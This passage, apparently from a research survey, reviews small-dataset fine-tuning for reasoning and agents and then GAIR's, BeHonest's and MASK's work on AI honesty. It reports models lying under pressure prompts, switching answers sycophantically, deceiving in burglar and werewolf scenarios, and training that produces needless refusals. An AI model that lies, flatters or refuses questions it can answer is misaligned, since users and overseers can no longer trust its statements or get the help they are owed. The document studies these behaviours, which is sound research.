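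The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, for 15 passes through the 800 examples. With 64 examples per batch, this took only about 190 parameter updates. The table compares the result with the original model and with versions trained on two much larger datasets. AIME is a difficult American competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems.

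| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

Ye and colleagues emphasize that LIMO uses about 1 percent as much data as earlier approaches. But training on NuminaMath made the model worse, so that dataset is easy to beat. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its solutions, although it also covers code, science and puzzles. LIMO beats OpenThoughts by about four problems on AIME, and its lead on the other nine tests makes the result more convincing.

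To test the first condition, the researchers trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 800 examples. Its developers had pretrained it on weaker mathematical data, and it scored only 9.2 percent on AIME. This is good evidence that the effect of LIMO's examples depends on what a model already knows. Size also mattered, since after the same training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5 percent and one with 72 billion scored 68.3 percent.

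The experiments on quantity only partly support "less is more", because a few examples brought most of the benefit but more of them still helped. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 percent on AIME with 400 examples and 69.6 percent with 2,000, which is better than LIMO itself. The first 400 examples added 41 points and the next 1,600 added 12.

### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

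Reinforcement learning doesn't require worked solutions, so selecting data for it means selecting problems. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) asked which problems are worth including. They used 8,523 competition problems from the MATH dataset and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted answer −1.

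Their method compares the model's progress on each problem with its average progress on all of them. Let $r_i^k$ be the reward on problem $i$ during pass $k$ through the data, and $r_{\text{avg}}^k$ the average reward over all problems during that pass. The problem's score is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}.$$

A problem scores 1 if its rewards match the average exactly. The researchers kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6. The table shows the calculation for three invented problems over four passes.

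| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all problems | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | | |
| Gradually learned | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.94 | keep |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| Always wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.49 | reject |

This makes intuitive sense. If every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, the model gets little information about which attempts to imitate.

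The selected problems worked about as well as the full set. The model averaged 40.5 percent on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the AMC 2023 competition before training, 57.0 percent after training on all 8,523 problems, and 58.1 percent after training on the selected 1,389. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much. Training on 1,389 randomly selected problems produced an average of only 49.4 percent, which is better evidence that the method picks useful problems.

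The saving is smaller than it looks, though, because a developer has to train on the full set and record the rewards before calculating the scores. The selection could reduce training overall if it also worked for later runs or other models, but the scores depend on how one particular model learns. The selected set also still requires considerable training, because the model writes eight solutions to each problem, or about 11,000 in total, on every pass.

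Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO's original 817 examples. It averaged 45.7 percent, well below the 58.1 percent from reinforcement learning, and its AIME score fell slightly below that of the untrained model. With s1, a reasoning dataset of 1,000 examples, the average was 38.0 percent. A survey, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), similarly reports that across the two projects, the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models, while the selected reinforcement-learning problems improved the smaller models that GAIR tested.

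### Learning to work as an agent

In September 2025, Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of examples to 78 with LIMI. Each example is the complete record of a software development or research task, including any user feedback. The records average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Together they total about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples, so the number of examples greatly understates the amount of training data.

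Sixty of the requests came from the work of professional developers and researchers. Many of the research requests were based on academic papers, and those that Xiao and colleagues cite were written by members of their own team.

The other 18 came from pull requests on GitHub. The researchers chose 100 projects with more than 10,000 stars (a measure of popularity) and sampled 100 pull requests from each. They excluded changes of 1,200 tokens or more and those that only edited Markdown files, which usually hold documentation. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to turn the rest into requests a developer might make, and four doctoral students checked that each request matched the original change.

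Several thousand requests remained. The team then picked the 18 that best matched its two areas of work. This step would be hard to reproduce because it has no precise rule.

Four doctoral students recorded the examples by working through the requests with GPT-5 in SII CLI, GAIR's software for running agents from a command line. They repeated each task until it succeeded, so the records include mistakes and recoveries but no final failures. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on the 78 records.

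For the main test they used AgencyBench, which then consisted of ten long tasks divided into stages. In one, the agent has to build the board game Gomoku for a web browser, starting with drawing the board and ending with a computer opponent that searches several moves ahead. The overall score averages three measures: the share of requirements met in the first response, the share of requests completed within three rounds, and the number of rounds left over.

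| Training data for GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 45.1% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% |
| AFM web agent | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| AFM code agent | 10,000 | 47.8% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |

The paper's headline result is a 53.7 percent relative improvement over training on 10,000 examples, a difference of 25.7 percentage points. That is large, but two of the three other datasets made GLM-4.5 worse, so they may simply be a poor fit for this benchmark.

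#### Who built the benchmark?

GAIR built AgencyBench itself, and all 15 people credited with the original version also co-wrote the LIMI paper. The team recorded the training examples and ran the test in the same software. One test task also uses a dataset from a paper that inspired some of the training requests. These overlaps give LIMI an advantage that the other models didn't have, though they don't show that any test task appeared in the training data.

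The gains were much smaller on benchmarks built by others. The paper reports that LIMI raised the average from 43.0 to 57.2 percent, but this average includes AgencyBench. On the seven outside scores alone, the average rose from 42.1 to 45.6 percent with SII CLI. Without SII CLI, Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 48.7 to 50.0 percent. The 78 examples seem to have taught the model a good deal about long tasks in this environment, but less about programming or using tools in general.

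A later finding from the same lab supports this reading. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark to 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, which take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens each. Models tested in different agent software tended to score highest in software that their own developers had made or that suited them especially well. On the new version, GPT-5.2 came first with 56.5 percent, and GLM-4.6, the successor to LIMI's base model, scored 38.6 percent. The paper reports no score for LIMI, and LIMI's earlier 73.5 percent isn't comparable because the tasks and scoring have changed.

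### Why small datasets matter for alignment

Small training sets can save time and compute. A developer who wants a model to refuse certain requests, or to stop and ask before deleting files, could write a few dozen examples in a week, and training on them takes little compute. Selecting the examples can take much more, however. LIMO's procedure starts by running a model on tens of millions of problems, and LIMI's examples required long sessions with one of the strongest models then available.

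Small datasets are also easier to check. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, or very roughly 560,000 words, which one person could read in a working week. A reviewer could remove every example that contains dangerous advice or a false claim, which isn't realistic with millions of examples. LIMI's 3.3 million tokens would take that person about a month, and a lot of that text is code and tool output. For LIMO, the researchers read many solutions to decide what a good one looks like, but then used the scoring program to make the final selection.

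Reading the examples shows how the developers want the model to behave, but not what it will do in cases the examples leave out, such as the disguised malicious requests that LIMA often failed to refuse. And if Zhou and colleagues are right that a model gets nearly all of its abilities from pretraining, it gets them from a body of text far too large for anyone to read.

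## When do a few examples suffice, and when do they fail?

If fine-tuning on 800 examples makes a model score much higher on mathematics problems, the examples may have added a new ability or brought out one it already had from pretraining. They may also have changed only the format of its answers, for instance by making it put the final number where a grading program reads it.

The explanations make different predictions. If the examples add an ability, they should also help a model with weak pretraining, and examples about geometry should help mainly with geometry. If they bring out an existing ability, the results should depend heavily on the model's pretraining and little on the examples' topic. If they change only the format, accuracy should stop rising once the answers have the right form.

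### How quickly does a model learn the format?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on training sets of different sizes and used GPT-4o to separate formatting mistakes from reasoning mistakes. In the Llama-3 models, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, both on school mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew, up to 7,500 examples for mathematics, so format alone can't explain the gains.

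Accuracy $P$ grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$, with $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b = 5$, for instance, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. Such a curve has no point where a small set is clearly enough, although it must flatten before accuracy reaches 100 percent.

Raghavendra and his co-authors also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7 percent of the test problems correctly, and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's grading prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time. LIMA's main evidence was preference ratings of this kind, which can evidently favor a well-presented wrong answer.

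The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a precise version. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a few added parameters. No one can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that reach that score, which gives an upper limit on it.

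Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2 percent on school mathematics, where the pretrained models tested had scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. Pretraining was essential, since the best program for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 with random parameters reached only 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version. But reaching the highest score with SmolLM3, another pretrained model, took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes.

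These results fit those of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a little information can produce a large gain and more information keeps helping. But they don't fully separate ability from format, because the shortest programs were mostly prompts, and a 545-byte program may work partly by specifying the answer's format.

### Does careful selection matter?

The best-known parallel to LIMO is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could answer. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring long traces.

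They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model GAIR used for LIMO, in 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent with budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning. Only 53.6 percent of the training solutions were correct, which suggests that the model wasn't learning mathematical facts from them.

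A random 1,000 examples from the same pool gave 36.7 percent, only four problems fewer than the 50.0 percent from the selected examples. The full pool gave 53.3 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for its benefit over the selected examples runs from −13 to +20 points, so it could be much better or much worse. The full pool also took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the selected examples.

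Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, tested the value of selecting examples more thoroughly. They sampled correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from a public collection, trained the same Qwen model on sets of different sizes, and averaged its results over at least eight attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. They also sorted the problems by how well existing models did on them.

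| Training data | All 30 problems | 10 medium problems | 12 hard problems | 4 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.6% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 100 examples | 8.3% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 examples | 45.0% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 examples | 55.7% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 66.7% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% |
| 20,000 examples | 63.8% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% |
| LIMO | 53.8% | 87.5% | 28.1% | 0% |

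LIMO's result held up well, within about three points of the 57.1 percent Ye and colleagues reported for the original 817 examples. But Sun and colleagues got equally good results from 1,000 examples that had long solutions but hadn't gone through LIMO's elaborate selection. The original s1 scored only 35.8 percent in their test, below its published figures, perhaps because those came from a single attempt per problem and the highest also used budget forcing.

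Sun and colleagues defined "medium" problems as those that models trained on small sets solved more than half the time, which partly explains the near-perfect scores on them. The results on hard problems are more informative. A long solution fails if any step fails, so if steps succeed independently, their success rates multiply. On one geometry problem, LIMO solved four sub-questions 100, 87.5, 87.5 and 25 percent of the time. The product of these rates is 19 percent, and LIMO solved the whole problem in 12.5 percent of attempts. More training data seems to make the individual steps more reliable.

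The best evidence that small training sets bring out an existing ability is that the topic of the examples hardly mattered. Models trained on 1,000 examples from a single branch of mathematics scored between 51.0 percent (calculus) and 58.6 percent (geometry) on the same mixed test.

In eight attempts per problem, the original Qwen model solved a third of the problems at least once, while LIMO solved nearly 88 percent. This doesn't show that LIMO gained a new ability, because eight attempts are too few to establish that the original model can't solve a problem, and it may not have worked at sufficient length. A fairer test would give the original model hundreds of attempts and a prompt to reason at length.

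### Structure and content

If the examples mainly show a model how to work through a problem, errors in them should do little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They damaged 4,618 correct solutions in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The table gives the model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests for each version.

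| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 56.7% |
| correct solutions | 66.3% |
| solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70 percent of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| all digits randomized | 2.7% |
| words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| all reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Shuffling the steps wiped out the whole gain, so the order of the reasoning matters. Content also matters, although the paper's subtitle says it doesn't. Correct solutions added 9.6 points. Using solutions with wrong final answers lost a third of that gain (3.2 points), even though most of their steps may have been correct.

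The test with removed words is relevant to LIMO's quality score, which rewards words such as "verify" and "perhaps". If a model can learn nearly as well without them, they probably indicate a careful solution but aren't what makes it useful for training.

These results also make it harder to separate ability from format. The order in which a model tries, checks and abandons ideas is a kind of format, but unlike the layout of an answer, it affects whether the answer is correct.

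### When more examples help

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained a different model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on LIMO's examples. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 49.1 to 56.5 percent. Training on 1,000 random examples from their own collection of DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave 57.8 percent, 100,000 random examples gave 67.5 percent, and 500,000 examples gave 72.3 percent. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters also kept improving up to 500,000 examples.

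Adding examples helped a larger model less. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised the MATH-500 score by 9.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but by 2.2 for one with 70 billion, which already scored 86.3 percent with the small set. On a harder science test the gains were closer, at 5.4 and 4.1 points, so the larger model may have gained less on MATH-500 partly because it had little room to improve. The larger set also meant much more training. The small Llama processed 80 times as many examples in total, because it went through the 1,000 examples ten times and the 100,000 examples eight times.

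For agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 24.3 percent of a set of real programming tasks after training on 10,000 examples, 26.3 percent after 31,600 and 39.7 percent after 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. This makes it unlikely that a few dozen examples would be enough for small models, though it doesn't directly contradict LIMI, whose base model was more than 40 times larger.

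In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), increasing a training set from 1,000 to 15,000 examples from the same source lowered the average score on four tests from 68.8 to 59.6 percent under ordinary prompts. More data can evidently hurt performance in some set-ups, but most of the other studies found that it brought steady or slowing gains.

#### Larger models can use harder examples

The best examples for one model may be poor ones for another. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (August 2026), Dang, Just and Jia had two large models answer about 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they kept either the answer to which the student model assigned the highest probability before training or the one to which it assigned the lowest.

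After one pass through the data, the probable answers worked better than the improbable ones at every model size. After five passes, they were still better for the smallest models. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.6 percent on MATH-500 with probable answers and 44.4 percent with improbable ones. After training on the improbable answers, it often just repeated itself. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the improbable answers were now better on nine of ten tests, though often by only a point or two. Dang and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from unfamiliar reasoning if they train for long enough.

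The researchers report the best of 20 saved versions of each model, chosen by test score, which inflates the results. The students also differ in more than size, since the one with 7 billion parameters specializes in mathematics and the one with 8 billion belongs to a newer generation. The study varied which answers the students saw, not how many, so it doesn't directly test the less-is-more hypothesis. It could help explain why LIMO's examples helped a model with 32 billion parameters so much over 15 passes but barely helped one with 3 billion.

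### Did the models already know the answers?

LIMO, s1 and both Berkeley studies used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training on LIMO's examples, this model did much better than the older Qwen1.5. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to better mathematical pretraining, but it could also come from test questions in Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for such contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by showing models only the first 60 percent of a question and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

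| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models could complete many truncated questions from older tests but none from the two newest, which appeared after Qwen2.5's release. This is strong evidence that the models had seen the older questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but no sign of memorization in LLaMA or OLMo models.

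Contamination can make useless training look effective. Reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but barely changed Llama's or lowered it. Wu and colleagues then trained the models on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards steadily improved performance. They argue that random rewards had made it easier for Qwen to retrieve memorized answers.

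GAIR's LIMR is directly exposed to this problem because it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the three older tests. Its advantage over random selection is more reliable than its absolute scores, since both runs started from the same model. The Berkeley finding that wrong solutions still help relied on the same tests, so it also needs checking on clean problems. The evidence for LIMO and s1 is indirect, since the table covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both teams checked their training sets for test questions, but those checks don't cover what the model saw in pretraining.

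#### GAIR's answers

Ye and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested LIMO on recent Chinese examinations and new school problems that GAIR wrote. The training examples contained no Chinese. With the original 817 examples, accuracy rose from 27.3 to 75.4 percent on the 2024 national high school competition and from 56.7 to 76.2 percent on GAIR's problems. Some of the exams may predate the end of Qwen2.5's pretraining, so the model could have seen them, but it is less likely to have seen GAIR's problems.

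AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5's release, and Sun and colleagues found the same general pattern on it as on AIME 2024. Again, 1,000 examples were enough for medium problems, and larger sets improved results on hard ones. Contamination therefore probably inflates the scores on older tests but doesn't explain the whole effect.

GAIR has also studied the two parts of the confound separately. In 2024 Ruijie Xu and colleagues found that the pretraining data of some models, including early versions of Qwen, might contain parts of common benchmarks. In 2025 Zengzhi Wang and colleagues gave Llama models additional training on high-quality mathematical text between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called mid-training. According to Wu and colleagues, this substantially improved the models both before and after reinforcement learning.

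The mid-training result is better evidence for the role of prior knowledge than the comparison between Qwen versions, because the researchers changed the mathematical training themselves. But it concerns reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. A direct test would fine-tune Llama on LIMO's examples with and without mid-training, then compare the two models on problems newer than all their training data.

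### What the number of examples leaves out

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that developers with a good supply of long, correct solutions could skip much of the laborious example selection used for LIMO and s1.

A strong model would still need to write the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and a student trained on its solutions benefits from that training, which the number of examples doesn't reflect. In the same study, 1,000 solutions from Gemini worked less well than 1,000 from DeepSeek-R1. The teacher also seems to limit what students can learn. DeepSeek-R1 solved the four hardest AIME problems in only 9.4 percent of attempts, and models trained on its solutions almost never solved them. Like the number of examples, the program lengths in the work of Vergara-Browne and colleagues understate the total work required, because they exclude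 the effort of finding the program.

For agents, the choice of benchmark matters as well, since LIMI's largest gain was on a test from its own lab.

### Conditions for success

About 100 examples may be enough to teach a format. For reasoning, 500 to 1,000 examples have worked when the base model had around 32 billion parameters and strong mathematical pretraining, and a stronger model wrote long, coherent solutions. The tasks also had to be within reach of a model that knew the relevant mathematics but didn't yet work through problems at length.

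Small sets of examples have helped small or weakly pretrained models much less. Even strong base models trained on them remained unreliable on hard problems, because one bad step could ruin a long solution. A developer who needs a model to get every step of a long task right will probably need more examples or a different kind of training.

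## How can a model be trained to admit what it does not know?

One set of examples can teach many different models to answer like an assistant, but teaching a model to say "I don't know" is harder because the right response depends on what that model knows. A question about a minor novelist may be easy for a large model and impossible for a small one. If both train on the same examples, the large model may learn to refuse questions it could have answered, and the small one may learn to make up answers.

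In *Alignment for Honesty* (NeurIPS 2024), GAIR's researchers built the training examples from each model's own answers to 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of short-answer trivia questions. They first estimated the model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer correctly and those it can't. They asked the model each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and calculated the share of answers that contained the correct one. This share is the question's expected accuracy. If the model names the right novelist in three of ten attempts, the expected accuracy is 0.3. The simplest training method treats a question as known if its expected accuracy is at least 0.1.

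### Scoring a model before and after training

To measure success, Yang and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after training. Learning to refuse shouldn't change what a model knows, so each refusal can be judged by how the original model answered the same question. Refusing is an improvement if the original answer was wrong, but if it was correct, training has probably made the model too cautious.

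Suppose the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the trained model responds as follows.

| | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions the original model got right | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| 40 questions it did not get right | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Let $K$ stand for questions in the first row and $U$ for those in the second. The three scores are

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{U_{\text{refused}}}{U_{\text{refused}} + U_{\text{wrong}}}, \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{K_{\text{refused}}}{K_{\text{all}}},$$

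$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\bigr).$$

Prudence is 30/40, or 0.75, and over-conservativeness is 6/60, or 0.10. Honesty is therefore 0.825. A model that always refuses or never refuses has an honesty score of 0.5.

If the trained model gave wrong answers to the six known questions instead of refusing them, its over-conservativeness score would fall to 0 and its honesty score would rise to 0.875, although most users would prefer the refusals. The equal weighting matters more as models improve. For a model that knows 90 of 100 answers, one more refusal among the ten unknown questions raises the honesty score as much as nine needless refusals lower it. A developer who optimized a strong model for this score could therefore make it very cautious.

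### Three ways to write the training examples

The plain-refusal method pairs each unknown question with a fixed apology and each known question with one of the model's own correct answers. This discards a lot of information, because training treats a question the model gets right once in ten attempts the same as one it always gets right.

The stated-confidence method keeps some of that information by adding a confidence statement to the answers for known questions. One version expresses the confidence as a number, such as "I'm about 90% confident", and the other expresses it in words.

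In the multiple-sample method, the researchers take ten of the model's responses to each question, replace the wrong ones with refusals, and train the model on all ten. A question with an expected accuracy of 0.3 becomes three examples with an answer and seven with a refusal. The training set is therefore ten times larger than with one example per question.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods mainly on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The table gives percentages for other TriviaQA questions and for Non-AmbigQA, a set of unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google. The Non-AmbigQA results show how well the training carries over to questions from another source.

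| Method | Prudence (TriviaQA) | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Prudence (Non-AmbigQA) | Over-conservativeness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50.1 |
| prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 57.4 |
| plain refusal | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 | 60.6 |
| confidence as a number | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 47.3 | 12.2 | 67.5 |
| confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 51.1 | 13.6 | 68.7 |
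| multiple samples | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 | 70.2 |

Telling the model that it may refuse helped, but training helped more. Training with multiple samples gave the highest honesty score on both sets, but the model then refused almost a quarter of the Non-AmbigQA questions that the original model had answered correctly. Part of the gain in prudence may come from a stricter threshold for treating a question as known. A question with an expected accuracy of 0.2 counts as known in plain refusal training, but in multiple-sample training the data contain four refusals for every answer to it.

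Stating confidence in words raised prudence on TriviaQA by about 11 points compared with plain refusal, while raising over-conservativeness by less than one point. This suggests that the model got better at telling known questions from unknown ones, rather than just refusing more questions overall.

The researchers also wrote questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model was very unlikely to know. The model refused to answer about a third of these questions after plain-refusal training and 80 to 87 percent after the other methods.

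Helpfulness on ordinary requests hardly changed. GPT-4 graded the original model's responses at 8.62 out of 10, compared with 8.61 after training with confidence in words and 8.56 after training with multiple samples. Most of those requests, such as writing tasks, don't call for a refusal, so the over-conservativeness scores are a better measure of the harm to users.

### BeHonest adds deception and consistency

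Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BeHonest*, GAIR's benchmark for honesty, tested nine models in ten scenarios that cover self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency.

The self-knowledge test used 7,648 questions that no model should be able to answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. The models were not told in the prompt that they could refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 21.8 percent for ChatGPT to 50.0 percent for Mistral-7b. ChatGPT did worst on two subsets of questions about things that don't exist, refusing only 8.9 percent of one and 6.4 percent of the other.

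Chern and colleagues also used a second set of questions, all answerable, and estimated what each model knew by sampling its answers, as in the earlier paper. Models correctly answered 88 to 96 percent of the questions they seemed to know. The self-knowledge rate, which also gives credit for refusing questions a model doesn't know, was 33 to 51 percent. GPT-4o had the highest rate, but the researchers point out that the leading models did well mainly because they knew more answers; refusals contributed almost nothing to their rates.

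The non-deceptiveness scenarios include sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. When users expressed a preference for one of two options, models switched to it between 24 and 80 percent of the time. In another, a model has to protect an expensive object by sending a burglar to a cheap one. In a third, it plays a werewolf in a party game and has to hide its identity from the other players.

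These last two are questionable tests of honesty, because lying to a burglar may be right and a werewolf who confesses is playing the game badly. The scores also depend on ability. Chern and colleagues attribute the low lying rates of two Llama 2 models in the burglar tasks to weak reasoning, because the models wrote that they were creating a "red herring" and then failed to create one. GPT-4o and ChatGPT did draw a moral distinction, refusing every time to help a burglar mislead the police, while Llama3-8b and two other models lied every time.

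The benchmark tests consistency by checking whether a model keeps its answers after irrelevant changes to the prompt and whether it stands by them when questioned. When asked if its own open-ended answers were reasonable, Llama3-70b said yes for 94.4 percent of them. But when a user replied "Are you sure?" and suggested a random wrong option, it kept its original multiple-choice answer only 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't tell whether inconsistency comes from dishonesty or from the way models generate text.

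*BeHonest* shows that a model can do well on one aspect of honesty and badly on another. Of the nine models tested, Mistral-7b was the most willing to refuse unanswerable questions, but it had the worst overall score for deceptiveness. Training a model to say "I don't know" is therefore no substitute for training it not to deceive.

### Not knowing is different from lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, makes this distinction precise. A model is inaccurate if what it believes, $B$, is false. It lies if it states something different from $B$, called $S$, in order to make someone believe $S$.

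The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent. A model that consistently gives 14 percent, both when asked and in a press release, is inaccurate but isn't lying. If another model gives 11.4 percent when asked but writes 4 percent in the press release because its instructions favour a low number, it is lying, even though its answer to the question was accurate. GAIR's honesty score would penalize the first model for not admitting ignorance, but it wouldn't detect the second model's lie because the test doesn't put models under pressure.

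Whether a language model has beliefs is a matter of debate. Ren and colleagues settle for a practical definition, which is a stable answer to a neutral question. The test works as follows:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to state a falsehood.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no facts add two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief on the matter.
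3. Have a second model extract the claim from each response, and compare the claims with a program.

They tested 30 models on about 1,500 such cases. Among the models they list, lie rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. No model shown openly told the truth in more than 46 percent of cases. The cases that were neither lies nor truthful answers were evasions or cases without a clear belief. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more often (the correlation with honesty was −0.60). Greater knowledge did not come with greater honesty, though the models also differ in how their developers trained them.

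The measurement is reasonably reliable. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic result 86.4 percent of the time. After GPT-4o had responded, they also took it out of its role and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of the clear cases.

#### What a high MASK score leaves out

The score counts a response as not lying if the model evades the question or has no stable belief. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *MASK*, notes that unclear beliefs raise a model's score, and that 25 to 35 percent of responses fall into these two groups. A model with no stable beliefs would score 100 percent. One of the benchmark's creators defends counting evasion this way in *The MASK Benchmark*, a LessWrong post, but adds that the test misses lies of omission, where a model misleads by leaving something out.

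Some prompts test whether a model obeys as much as whether it deceives. According to Scale Labs, about half of the disinformation prompts ask directly for a falsehood. A model that complies may mislead people who later read the text, but it isn't deceiving the person who asked for it.

Scores have risen a lot since the first results. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 percent without extended reasoning and 82.1 percent with it, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95.3 percent with reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, gives 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Progress is uneven across developers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 percent on a stricter version of the score, while the other models in the comparison scored around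 45 percent.

It isn't clear how far these gains carry over to other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a game that requires deceiving other players, and found no significant relation. With so few models, only a strong relation would have shown up. Winning also takes skill, so a model that lies readily could still lose.

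### Why models learn to guess

GAIR's researchers treat admitting ignorance as something a model has to learn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models don't already do this because the usual tests reward guessing.

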